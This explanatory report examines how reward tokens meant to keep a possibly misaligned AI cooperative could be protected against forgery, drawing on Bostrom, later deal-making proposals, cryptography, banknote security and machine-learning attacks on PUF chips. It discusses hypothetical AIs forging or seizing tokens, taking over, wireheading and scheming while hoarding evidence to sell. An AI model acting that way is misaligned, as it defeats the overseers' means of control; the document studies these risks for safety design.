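# Protections against counterfeit AI rewards that do and do not depend on the counterfeiter's ability

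## How would an AI be paid in something only humans can issue?

A reward token is an object, a number or a quantum state that an AI system values and that, by design, only certain humans can create. The idea comes from research on how people might keep an AI cooperative even if its aims turn out to differ from theirs. The humans hand out tokens in return for good behaviour, and the AI behaves well because it wants more of them. An AI that learns to make tokens for itself no longer needs the humans, and the arrangement collapses. So a great deal rests on the protection against counterfeiting, and the counterfeiter may one day be more capable than the people who designed that protection. (These tokens have nothing to do with the fragments of text, also called tokens, in which language models read and write.)

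The best-known version appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that would be far more intelligent than any human. Its ninth chapter reviews ways to control such a machine, including confining it, weakening it, and setting tripwires that shut it down. It also covers what Bostrom calls incentive methods, which let the machine further its own goals by serving its makers.

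### Bostrom's reward tokens

Bostrom first considers offering the AI something that almost any agent could use, such as resources. But people who don't know what an AI wants can't tell how much would be enough, and an AI with large ambitions might run extreme risks for a small chance of controlling much of the universe. Outweighing that chance could take a very large reward. He therefore proposes that the designers also choose what the AI wants. In his simplest example, they give it the single final goal (something it values for its own sake) that nobody ever presses a particular red button in a command bunker. The button need not be connected to anything and could be made of Play-Doh. The AI need never find out whether anyone pressed it, as long as it believes the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves its makers than if it rebels.

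Reward tokens are a refinement of the reward button. Before creating the AI, the designers generate sequences of numbers that serve as keys to ciphers, and they build a strong desire for those sequences into the AI's motivation system. They store the keys securely, where they can destroy them quickly if the AI tries to seize them, and release them at a steady rate as long as the AI cooperates. Because the AI's goal refers to keys that existed before it did, the humans can't replace a destroyed key with a new one, which is why the threat to destroy keys has force. Bostrom credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman in an endnote.

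Another endnote deals with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. Bostrom grants that the AI could rewire itself to believe that a token had arrived, but it would gain nothing by doing so if its designers had made it want tokens rather than just the belief that it has them.

The payment schedule matters as much as the keys. Bostrom gives the AI a bounded utility function, which caps how much it can value any outcome. The first token takes the AI 99% of the way to that cap, the second covers 99% of what remains, and so on. After n tokens, 0.01ⁿ of the original gap is left. Such an AI always cares far more about the next token than about all the later ones together, which discourages long plots. Bostrom then supposes that defecting always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating carries a risk below 1%.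 If R is the utility the AI can still gain, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99R = 0.9801R, counting the next token alone. Defection is worth at most 0.98R, even if success brings every remaining token at once, provided that an AI whose defection fails gets nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worth more, though at these limits by only 0.0001R.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an AI that can compute the keys for itself, because it loses nothing if the humans destroy everything in the vault. Bostrom doesn't specify a cipher, but in an endnote he calls one certain to withstand a superintelligent code-breaker "a nontrivial challenge". Random numbers might leave traces in the brain of somebody who saw them, or in the microstructure of the device that produced them, and the AI might recover the numbers from those traces. If the designers used pseudorandom numbers, which a program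 computes from a short starting value called a seed, the AI might guess or discover the seed. It could also build large quantum computers, or discover physical phenomena that make new kinds of computer possible. Some of these methods attack the cipher, while others rely on leaks from the physical world, which no choice of cipher would stop.

His other worries would remain even with perfect keys. The AI may not trust the operator, who could change his mind, demand more, fail to notice that the AI has done its part, or become incapacitated. Together, these risks might look worse to the AI than the risk of trying to take over the reward mechanism. For an unconfined superintelligence, the takeover could be "like taking candy from a baby". The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a Transformer article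 about later proposals to bargain with AI systems, gives an example of a reward that could backfire. If developers offered $5,000 for every verifiable piece of evidence of an AI's past scheming, the AI might conclude that it should scheme without getting caught and keep the evidence to sell.

Another reason to favour tokens, which Bostrom calls esoteric, is that an AI can't be sure it isn't living in a computer simulation. If it wants as much of the universe as it can get, it may ignore that possibility, since there is little to win inside a simulation. An AI that wants only a few tokens can't ignore it, because a simulator could easily supply them. If such an AI thinks most simulators would reward cooperation, it might cooperate even when it has the power to take over.

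### One token a day

Suppose a company runs an AI system that does research. Each evening a small office reviews the day's work and, if satisfied, releases one reward token. The office is the *issuer*, meaning the humans or human institution that create and hand out reward tokens. The *verifier* is whatever person, device or program accepts or rejects a claimed token. A *forgery* is a token that the verifier accepts although the issuer never issued it. A *duplicate* is an extra copy of a genuine token.

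Forgery and duplication are separate problems. If the tokens are numbers, as in Bostrom's scheme, anyone who holds one can easily copy it. This does no harm if the AI's goal counts distinct tokens, since a duplicate doesn't add to the total. It becomes a problem when the company runs a thousand copies of the AI and each copy's goal is to receive tokens itself. One copy can then send the same token to all the others, rewarding them whether or not they worked. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought for paying AI systems ordinary wages, addresses a similar question. If the running copies value one another's income as much as their own, paying one is enough to keep them all cooperative. If they don't value it at all, each needs its own wage, so the paper recommends paying each to be safe. That is enough when the wage is money, but an issuer of numerical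 tokens would also have to ensure that each token was valuable to only one copy.

Tokens can be verified privately or publicly. Private verification requires the issuer's secret, such as the office's list of valid numbers, so the AI has to submit each token and wait for an answer. The AI must take the office's word that its pay is good, which adds to the distrust that worried Bostrom, but the office sees every attempt to pass a false token and can stop answering after a few failures. In public verification, anyone, including the AI, can check a token without being able to make one. This lets the AI confirm that it received the real thing, but it can also test as many guesses as its computers allow without anyone knowing. Bostrom's scheme is in effect public, since the test is inside the AI's own motivation system.

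The example assumes that the office can tell a good day's work from a bad one and pays when it has promised to. It also assumes that the AI can't steal tokens, trick the office into releasing them or tamper with the verifier. The most important assumption is that the AI wants genuine tokens. "Wants" need not imply any inner experience here. Transformer suggests a working definition, on which an AI wants something if getting it would meaningfully change the AI's behaviour. The example assumes that a real token changes this AI's behaviour, rather than a higher counter reading or a false belief that a token has come.

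An AI might also care where a token came from. If it valued only tokens that the office had actually issued, it would have no use for its own forgeries, and the office would have to worry only about outsiders who tried to pay the AI with counterfeits. Bostrom's AI values certain numbers, though, and a key that it works out for itself is the same number as the key in the vault. Designers would be unwise to count on getting an AI that cares about a token's origin. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that current training methods are imprecise and that developers shouldn't expect to hit any precise target in an AI's preferences. It is safer to assume that the AI will be content with anything that passes an honest check, so the check has to be one that the AI can't pass with a forgery.

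### Money, compute and promises

Most later writers have dropped the special token and gone back to offering goods that an AI could use for whatever ends it has, a kind of payment that Bostrom feared would cost too much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "rewarding cooperation" in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. His examples include limited control over a safe cluster of computers, a say over what happens to future copies of the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and limited power to act in the real world once people have vetted the request. He favours such rewards because developers may not know what their AI values, and freedom and resources are useful under almost any set of values.

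There is almost nothing to forge when the reward is computing power, because a processor either runs the AI's program or it doesn't. Humans have to guard against seizure instead, and Carlsmith accepts that a sufficiently dominant AI could get more of any such reward by taking over. He is most hopeful about weaker systems, such as the "early schemers" that Stastny and colleagues analysed in 2025, which are already misaligned but not in a good position to seize power.

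One of his suggestions is closer to the daily token. If an AI has come to value some part of the process that rewarded it in training, its developers might offer it control over that part. In the running example, the office would pay the AI by giving it the mint. The AI would then have no need to forge tokens, but the office would have nothing left to offer it the next day.

*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes paying AIs in money, and it answers Bostrom's worry about price by training them so that extra resources matter less and less to them. Its main example uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose the AI sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and bring it practically unlimited wealth, and expects to have nothing if it fails. Utility can't rise above 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the AI also sees only a 51%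 chance that the humans would honour an offer of x dollars. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x passes 100 × ln 51, or a little over $393. The paper puts the necessary offer at about $394, or roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same 50% chance would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted the humans completely.

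This approach closely resembles Bostrom's. For an AI that starts with nothing, $394 brings about 98% of all the utility it could ever have, much as Bostrom's first token brings 99%. But an AI that wants money doesn't need to counterfeit banknotes or tamper with bank records, because humans other than the developer can pay it, and so can other AIs. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers whether outsiders could outbid the developer and argues that the outcome would depend on whom the AI trusts. If the AI thinks the developer has a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has no more than a 50% chance of paying anything, it stays with the developer even when the outsider offers the whole universe. Money therefore has to rely on the developer's credibility, where tokens rely on being hard to forge. That seems a weaker guarantee, since it lasts only until some outsider earns a better reputation.

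Many of the proposals involve promises of later payment. Carlsmith suggests that developers could save copies of today's AIs, use better tools in future to work out which of them really cooperated, and reward those. Some proponents would have the company donate money earmarked for a particular AI to a foundation, whose trustees would hold most of it until somebody could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. An AI gains nothing by forging such a promise to itself. Instead, the AI has to beware of fakes, because researchers often deceive AIs during safety tests. According to Transformer, Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton that companies adopt formal honesty policies, under which every genuine offer would carry a credible "honest" tag. The company would issue the tag and the AI would verify it, so the tag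 would itself need protection against forgery by anyone who attached it to an offer they didn't mean to keep.

There is little evidence that payment changes how current AI systems behave. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus, an early Anthropic model, object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

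*Risk-Averse AIs* also explains why its authors don't pay AIs in "points", a score that the developer controls and the closest thing in the paper to Bostrom's tokens. Points would cost very little, but training might make an AI care about points without making it care *only* about points. An AI that also wanted as many paperclips as possible could be cautious about its score and still gamble on a takeover to get more paperclips. Resources can be turned into paperclips or nearly anything else, so the authors conjecture that an AI trained to be cautious about resources would end up cautious about whatever it ultimately values. They report that in their first experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. Those high stakes were hypothetical, and no one can safely train an AI on a real chance to take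 over the world. The objection to points also applies to Bostrom's tokens. A forgery-proof token restrains an AI only to the extent that it cares about tokens, and the passage in *Superintelligence* assumes that designers could make an AI want tokens without leaving it any competing desire.

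## What makes a protection depend on the counterfeiter's ability?

Suppose the designers have achieved what *Superintelligence* assumes, and the AI at the research company wants only genuine tokens. The office could pay it in slips of paper printed with an ink whose recipe only the office knows, or in long random numbers that the office checks against a private list of valid ones. Today's forgers might fail to counterfeit either. They can't copy the ink because they lack the recipe or the laboratory to work it out, but a better chemist could change that. Greater skill wouldn't help them guess a valid number, because the numbers are random and there are too many possibilities to try.

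Cryptographers have long drawn a similar distinction. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon excluded concealment methods such as invisible ink, which he considered mainly a psychological problem. He also excluded methods such as speech inversion, which an enemy could defeat with special equipment, because he considered them a technological problem. He kept only systems that had to withstand an enemy who knew that there was a message and had any equipment needed to intercept and record it.

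### A claim about a class of forgers

Every protection against forgery rests on a claim of the following form:

*Every forger in the class A gets a forgery accepted with probability at most ε.*

The office first makes its secret choices at random. The forger then sees whatever the scheme allows, such as tokens already issued and the verifier's answers to earlier attempts. The number ε should be tiny, and "every" means that the bound must hold even for the best forger in the class.

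A protection is *capability-relative* if A contains only forgers with limited skill, knowledge or equipment, such as those who use known methods or don't own a certain kind of press. It is *capability-invariant* if A contains every forger within a stated resource or physical limit, however skilled. Neither term is standard. This report uses them because established terms distinguish kinds of capability-invariant protection, but none covers capability-relative protections in general.

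A capability-invariant claim can cover every algorithm that finishes within a set number of steps. For example, the claim might be that no program running for at most 2¹⁰⁰ steps has more than a 1 in 2²⁸ chance (about 1 in 270 million) of producing a valid token. Cryptographers call this computational security. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), which proposed public-key cryptography, defined it as security that comes from the amount of computation an attack requires and would fail against unlimited computation. Theorists usually replace the set number of steps with "polynomial time", which lets the forger's running time grow as any fixed power of the key's length. In *Lecture 3* of a Princeton course, Barak (2007) calls this a convention for teaching and says that in practice one has to work out the actual numbers.

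Computational security depends on a forger's computing resources but not on their skill at finding better algorithms, because the security claim already covers the best algorithm that runs within a set number of steps. It does not cover a forger who can run more steps, and one who can run enough of them needs no skill. Barak points out that about ten lines of code will break any cipher whose key is shorter than the message, if the attacker can wait for roughly 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the key in bits.

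A stronger claim covers every algorithm, however long it runs. Diffie and Hellman called this unconditional security, and it is now usually called information-theoretic security. It doesn't need a hardness assumption, which is an unproved claim that some problem has no feasible solution, but it does restrict how the office can verify tokens. Diffie and Hellman observed that public-key systems can't have it, because the public information determines which member of a finite set is the secret, and unlimited computation can search the whole set. A numerical token that the AI can check for itself can't have it either, because an AI with unlimited computation could try every number until one passed.

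The strongest claim covers every physically possible process. It matters when the token is a physical object, because a forger can do more to an object than compute on a string of digits. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prove such a claim for tokens made of quantum states. The forger may apply any operation that quantum theory permits, and the proof must find the best possible cheating strategy or at least an upper limit on its success. These proofs assume that everyone involved obeys quantum mechanics and that nobody can access another party's devices or stored data. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security too, since computing power makes no difference to it, although it depends on quantum theory being correct.

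### The program that already knows the answer

The definition would be useless if the office didn't choose its secrets after the forger's method is fixed. For any number in the vault, some short program just prints that number, and that program belongs to every class of algorithms described above. But the probability in the claim is taken over the office's random choice, so a program that prints one particular number will almost always print the wrong one.

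Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, examined a case that involves no random choice. A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. It is called collision resistant if, roughly, nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of inputs that give the same output. Collisions must exist because there are more inputs than outputs, so a short program that prints one must also exist, even if no human could write it down. An efficient algorithm for finding a collision in a given function therefore always exists. Rogaway says people mean that no such algorithm is "known to man". A Cryptography Engineering blog post, *A footnote on collision-resistance*, makes the same point about SHA-512, a widely used hash function.

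Read literally, that claim depends on the forger's ability and doesn't cover a superhuman forger. The traditional solution is to treat the hash function as chosen at random from a large family, so that no program can have the answer built in. Rogaway finds this unconvincing for SHA-1, an older standard, because the American standards agency NIST never indicated that it had picked the function at random. An issuer of reward tokens is in a better position because it can choose its function at random and keep a record that it did.

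### Kerckhoffs's principle

The habit of assuming that the enemy has more than he may actually have goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published an article on military cryptography in 1883. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists his six rules for a cipher system. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not require secrecy and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, all the security lies in the key, and designers assume everything else is public.

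Early ciphers broke this rule. Caesar's cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. Diffie and Hellman note that it protected a message only as long as the method stayed secret. After the invention of the telegraph, people began to distinguish the general system from the particular key. A thief who got hold of a cipher machine then still couldn't read messages sent later under new keys.

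Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system as safe, because it is pessimistic, and as realistic in the long run, because enemies find things out. He also showed that the assumption is less restrictive than it seems. If an enemy can't tell which of three ciphers someone used, the choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key, with a probability for each option. A secret design is therefore a kind of key, though often one with few plausible values.

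Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a protection can't rely on the forger not knowing its design, but it can still rely on the forger lacking other things. A capability-invariant protection doesn't rely on the forger lacking skill either. Goldreich (2019) explains the reason for this caution in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*. He argues that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try something the designer didn't envisage, so designers can justify assumptions about the attacker's computing abilities but not about its strategy.

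Petitcolas also concludes from the rules that a secure system should have few secrets and that they should be easy to replace. Bostrom's tokens do poorly on the second requirement because the office couldn't replace a leaked set.

### Why more intelligence might not help

Shannon's paper mentions a puzzle in which one of 27 coins is counterfeit and slightly lighter than the rest, and the solver has to find it with a balance. Someone who compares the coins in pairs may need 13 weighings. A better method takes three. The solver weighs nine coins against another nine, which shows which group of nine contains the light coin, then divides that group into threes, and so on. Intelligence can help a solver find this method, but even the most intelligent solver can't guarantee success in two weighings, because each weighing has three possible results and two weighings therefore have only nine, too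 few to tell 27 coins apart.

The argument that a token could withstand a superhuman forger has the same shape:

1. Whatever the forger does to produce a token, it does by running some algorithm on some hardware.
2. The hardware can carry out at most T steps while the token still matters.
3. No algorithm that takes at most T steps produces an acceptable forgery with probability greater than ε.
4. Therefore the forger succeeds with probability at most ε.

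Step 1 is meant to cover any attacker. Barak imagines one who uses networks, supercomputers, analog or biological components and "particularly gifted mathematicians". Cryptographers represent any such attacker as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The choice of model matters little, because a task that takes T steps in one standard formulation takes at most cTᵈ in another, where c and d are constants. Barak notes that scientists are still studying whether the model captures everything that can be computed efficiently in the physical universe, and that quantum computers pose the main challenge to it. Designers can account for quantum computers by also making a claim about quantum algorithms.

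Step 1 is easier to accept for an AI than for a human, because an AI is already a program running on hardware. Barak's model allows programs up to T characters long, so if T is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, a system with a trillion weights is far below the limit. The model also lets an algorithm start with useful facts built in. The claim would therefore still cover an AI that had worked on the mathematics for a century before the office drew its random numbers, as long as the results fit into the program.

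Step 2 is about machines, and a more capable AI could have an advantage here by designing faster chips or acquiring more of them. The office has to set T far beyond what any AI could reach, and that margin depends partly on the energy needed for each guess. Information-theoretic security doesn't need step 2. For quantum tokens, "physical process" replaces "algorithm" throughout.

### What if people only think the claim is true?

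Nobody has proved the remaining step, step 3, for computational security. Goldreich writes that the only justification for assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse) exist is the combined beliefs of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Diffie and Hellman described the ultimate test of a cipher as an assault by skilled cryptanalysts under the most favourable conditions. If those researchers and cryptanalysts are all human, then the evidence for step 3 depends on human skill, which the definition was supposed to exclude.

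A capability-invariant claim can be false, and one example is the claim that no method can break a simple substitution cipher. Such a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a secret table, its key, and there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible tables. Shannon calculated that a machine trying one table every microsecond would take trillions of years. Yet people solve these ciphers by hand. Counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter message cuts the number of possible tables by a factor of about a trillion, and the solver can then test guesses about single letters. Shannon notes that if each test could halve the possibilities, 88 tests would be enough. According to Diffie and Hellman, people in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often argued that a cipher was strong because it had an astronomical number of keys, and even the algebraist Cardano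 made this mistake.

Diffie and Hellman also described a "quasi secure" cipher, for which an efficient attack exists but is infeasible to find, even for the designer. They saw essentially no practical difference between this and a secure cipher. That is right if the attack is infeasible for anyone to find. But people can observe only that nobody has found it yet, and a superhuman forger might.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) takes its title from logicians' notation for statements about all cases (Π₁) and statements that some case exists (Σ₁). It argues that a proof can assure that a program is safe on every input, whereas testing can't. But even a proof protects the deployed system only under conditions that the proof doesn't establish. For example, the program that checks the proof must be sound, and the mathematical definition of safety must match what people mean by it. Information-theoretic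 claims come with proofs, so they avoid most of the objection but not all of it.

Cryptographers can prove that any program that breaks a scheme could be converted into a program that solves some well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. Rogaway points out that such a proof can work without anyone understanding the attacker. In that case, anyone who has an effective means of attack, even a sealed device or a brain, also has an effective means of solving the underlying problem. An AI that could forge the office's tokens could therefore be used to solve that problem, whether or not its makers knew how it forged them. The proof doesn't show that the problem is hard, but it lets people judge the hardness of one problem instead of having to trust each new scheme separately.

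If the objection is right, a small ε understates the risk when it is quoted as the whole risk. Suppose the office thinks there is a 5% chance that step 3 is false, and makes the worst-case assumption that a superhuman forger would then always succeed. Even if steps 1 and 2 are certain, the chance of forgery could be as high as 0.05 + ε, so it hardly matters whether ε is one in 270 million or one in a trillion.

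The two kinds of protection still differ. The claim made for secret ink never covered a superhuman forger, so it gives the office no bound against one. The ink also protects less as the forger's chemistry improves, whereas step 3, if true, stays true however capable AI systems become. Doubt about step 3 is a reason to trust computational security less, and how much less depends on the evidence for each hardness assumption.

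### Ink, random numbers and proof of work

The ink fails Kerckhoffs's test because a forger who knows the recipe needs only the ingredients. Even if the office follows Shannon and treats the recipe as its key, every slip it issues carries a sample of the ink, so the AI gets new evidence about the key each evening. Hull, Sattath and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantum Technology for Economists* that counterfeiters can reverse-engineer inks, and that no physical law prevents someone from copying ordinary money atom by atom. The claim for the ink is therefore capability-relative: it holds only for forgers who lack certain knowledge and equipment, though it might still hold for years.

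A random 256-bit number has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷. Suppose the office has 10,000 unissued numbers in the vault, enough for 27 years of daily pay, and the AI submits a million guesses. Its chance of matching any of them is at most 10⁶ × 10⁴ / 2²⁵⁶, which is less than one in 10⁶⁷. The calculation doesn't depend on the AI's skill or computing power, so the bound holds for any algorithm, however long it runs.

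A token's secret number gives protection that doesn't depend on the counterfeiter's ability only if the number is truly random, not computed from a seed, and the AI has to bring each guess to the office. If the office publishes a hash of every number so that the AI can check its own pay, the AI can also use the hashes to test guesses itself. The protection then holds only against algorithms with limited running time, and only on the assumption that the hash is hard to invert. Whether the same kind of token's protection depends on the counterfeiter's ability can therefore vary with how the office makes and checks it.

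Proof of work is harder to classify. Bitcoin uses it to make adding entries to its shared record take a lot of computation. The office could announce a fresh phrase each day and accept as a token any number that, when hashed together with the phrase, gives an output beginning with 40 zero bits. Checking a token takes one hash. If the hash function has no shortcuts, each try at finding a token has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, so finding one takes about 1.1 trillion tries on average. That takes about 18 minutes on a machine that makes a billion tries a second, and about one second on a thousand such machines.

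If there are no shortcuts, a forger who makes at most T tries succeeds with probability at most T/2⁴⁰, however skilled the forger is. The bound is therefore capability-invariant in form, but it protects only while T is well below a trillion, and an AI can exceed that limit by renting more machines. If the AI also found a way to compute the hash in half the steps, it would produce tokens twice as fast. Hull and colleagues mention that cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin are also open to attack by quantum computers.

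A protection that assumes a limit on the forger's steps also assumes a limit on the forger's equipment, so in practice the two kinds of protection differ in how much more work it takes to forge a token than to issue one. With a well-designed cryptographic token, the issuer does a fraction of a second's work and the forger faces about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. With proof of work, both do the same work, because the issuer holds no secret and has to search just as the AI does. Requiring more leading zeros in the hash increases the work equally for both. Proof of work can show that somebody did the computation for a token, but not whether it was the issuer or the AI. If a forger could plausibly exceed the assumed limit, the protection in effect depends on the forger's ability, whatever form the claim takes.

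## Do banknote features and hard-to-copy objects stop a more capable maker?

Governments have long relied on protections like the office's secret ink against forgers with a great deal to gain. Three kinds of verifier check modern banknotes. Shoppers and cashiers feel the paper and the raised lines left by an engraved printing plate, look for a watermark, and tilt the note to see the ink change colour. Vending machines and cash counters read magnetic inks and fluorescent strips. Central banks check notes again when they come back through the banking system.

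Governments also try to stop forgers from producing a plausible note at all. In the United States, banknote paper and some inks are exclusive to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing. Under an international agreement, commercial colour printers detect major currencies and do not print them, and scanners and image-editing software contain similar blocks. According to the US National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), these blocks deter casual counterfeiters but would not stop a determined hacker.

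### Five classes of counterfeiter

The study doesn't look for a feature that nobody could copy. It advises designers to maximise the time, effort and skill that a convincing imitation takes, and it assesses each feature separately against five classes of forger:

- primitive counterfeiters, who alter notes by hand, for instance by pasting new numbers on a $10 bill to make it look like $100
- opportunists, typically about 18 years old, who print a few notes at a time on home equipment
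- petty criminals, who use much the same equipment with better paper and inks, often for years
- professional criminals, who may use commercial printing presses and who pass notes through criminal networks
- state-sponsored counterfeiters, who can make their own paper, inks and engraved plates

The committee concluded that the features on the dollar notes of the time did not significantly deter the last two classes. The United States relied on the Secret Service against those forgers, since it could raid the stockpiles that large-scale forgers build up. The notes were therefore claimed to be secure only against weaker forgers, so by their designers' own account their protection depended on the forger's ability.

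The best-known product of the top class of counterfeiters is the "supernote", a counterfeit $100 bill that duplicates nearly all the security features of a real one. By 2007 the US government had said it suspected North Korea of involvement, and press reports put the value passed since 1989 at more than $45 million. Supernotes would fool most cash handlers and some machines, but the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service could still identify them. An experienced cash handler detected the first one because it felt wrong. In the Secret Service's figures for the 2005 fiscal year, notes from state-sponsored presses made up about $5.3 million of the $61 million in known counterfeits passed worldwide, but $3.9 million of the $4.8 million passed outside the United States. The forgers made supernotes without any scientific discovery, by acquiring equipment that the bill's designers had assumed they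 would lack.

Cheaper equipment has had a similar effect among less capable counterfeiters. In 1995, fewer than 20% of the counterfeiting operations that the US authorities shut down used digital processes. By 2001 the share was 93%. Without becoming better engravers, forgers could now use scanners and ink-jet printers to make notes good enough to fool a busy cashier. In *Is That Real?* (2006), the National Research Council warned that counterfeiting could change further as printers improved, specialist materials became easier to buy and people shared expertly prepared image files.

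Even so, few counterfeits circulate. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reported that about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes were removed from circulation in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before and 14 for every million genuine notes. Most were easy to detect because they had no security features or very poor imitations of them. The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* put the German share at just under 68,000 notes and the loss at €4 million, and said that counterfeiters had concentrated on simple copies of medium-value notes. These figures mostly describe weak forgers, and they can't include forgeries that passed every check. They are good evidence that banknotes' protections work against the people who usually attack them, but not that they would stop a more capable forger.

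A banknote forger also has to hand the fake to someone else, who may detect it. A reward token may lack this protection. The National Research Council illustrates its value with a simple model of how fakes circulate. One hypothetical feature deters only 10% of attempts to make a counterfeit but 90% of attempts to pass one. Another does the reverse. Under the committee's assumptions, the first leaves a third as much counterfeit money in circulation as the second. A fake that is easy to spot can be caught each time it changes hands, but an AI that can check its own tokens never has to pass them to anyone else.

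### Fingerprints made of manufacturing flaws

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is an object whose random flaws serve as a fingerprint. Unlike an ink, it has no secret recipe for a counterfeiter to find, because even the manufacturer can't control the flaws. In optical versions, laser light scatters through a material and produces a grainy image called a speckle pattern. In electronic versions, tiny variations between a chip's wires and transistors affect how fast signals travel.

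Suppose the office pays the AI in such chips. It could check them as follows:

1. Before issuing a chip, the office sends it a random selection of inputs, called challenges, and records its outputs, called responses, in a private table.
2. The office gives the chip to the AI.
3. When the AI presents the chip as a token, the office picks challenges from the table that it hasn't used before.
4. The chip responds, and the office compares the responses with its table. It allows some errors, because temperature and voltage affect the chip.
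5. The office crosses out those challenges, since anyone who overheard the exchange could repeat the answers.

A forger who made a new chip would gain nothing, because the office has no table of its responses. The randomness of the flaws matters mainly for stopping duplicates. But if the office sees only the responses, a program that predicts them will work as well as a duplicate chip.

*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) sets out three requirements for a "strong" PUF, the kind that accepts a vast number of challenges. It must be impossible for anyone, including the manufacturer, to build a second object that behaves the same way. It must also be impossible to read out all the responses in a limited time, such as several weeks, and hard to predict the response to a new challenge from known responses.

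The second requirement is easy to meet. A chip that takes 64-bit challenges has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) of them, and reading them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. The third has caused most of the trouble, for much the same reason that a substitution cipher is easy to solve despite having 26! possible keys.

### How a program learns the fingerprint

In an arbiter PUF, one of the simplest designs, two electrical signals race through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight on or swap paths. A component at the end, the arbiter, outputs a single bit that records which signal arrived first. Each stage gives one signal a small lead that depends on the chip's flaws, and every swap reverses the effect of the leads built up before it. In the standard model, the response of a chip with 64 stages is the sign of

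w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ + w₆₅

where the w's are fixed numbers that describe the chip. Each x is +1 or −1, depending on whether the number of swaps from that stage onwards is even or odd. Anyone who knows the challenge can work out the x's. So a forger who wants all 2⁶⁴ responses has only 65 numbers to estimate.

Even a few responses can help a forger predict another. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the example of a toy chip with three numbers, each drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Suppose three responses show that w₁ + w₂ + w₃, w₁ + w₂ − w₃ and w₁ − w₂ + w₃ are all positive. Adding the last two shows that w₁ is positive. A forger who then guesses that w₁ − w₂ − w₃ is also positive will be right a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

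Rührmair and colleagues estimated the numbers with logistic regression, a statistical method that adjusts them until they fit the known responses as well as possible. They also attacked XOR designs, in which several arbiter circuits receive the same challenge and the chip outputs only whether an odd number of them answered 1. They used another method to attack feed-forward designs, in which the race so far determines some of the later swaps. A survey, *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), notes that accuracy alone is misleading, because attacks on two designs can reach the same accuracy using very different numbers of challenge-response pairs. The table therefore gives both the accuracy and the number of pairs.

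| Design | Pairs used by the attacker | Accuracy on new challenges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter, 64 stages | 2,555 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| One arbiter, 128 stages | 5,570 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR of four arbiters, 64 stages | 12,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR of six arbiters, 64 stages | 200,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR of five arbiters, 128 stages | 500,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
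| Feed-forward, eight loops, 64 stages | 50,000 | 99.5% (best of 40 runs) | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR of seven arbiters | 2.4 million or 20 million, in two separate studies | over 90% | Fei and colleagues |

The first attack took 0.13 seconds on a computer worth less than €1,000. The 2010 results came from simulated chips, but the attacks on XOR designs still worked when the researchers corrupted some of the training data, if they used three or four times as much data. The models were also more consistent than real chips. A real 64-stage arbiter chip gives the same answer only about 95% of the time when its temperature changes by 45°C and its voltage by 2%. An office that tolerates that many errors from a genuine chip can't reject a model that is right 99% of the time.

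Designers could answer by combining more arbiters. In 2010 the attackers could not break an XOR of eight arbiters with 512 stages. In 2015 Becker presented figures for 64-stage chips in which each extra arbiter multiplied the number of pairs needed by roughly 7 to 10, from 12,000 for four arbiters to 350 million for nine. An AI that held the chip and could query it a million times a second would collect 350 million pairs in about six minutes, though training a model on them would take longer. Designers also can't keep adding arbiters, because the chip's errors increase exponentially with their number.

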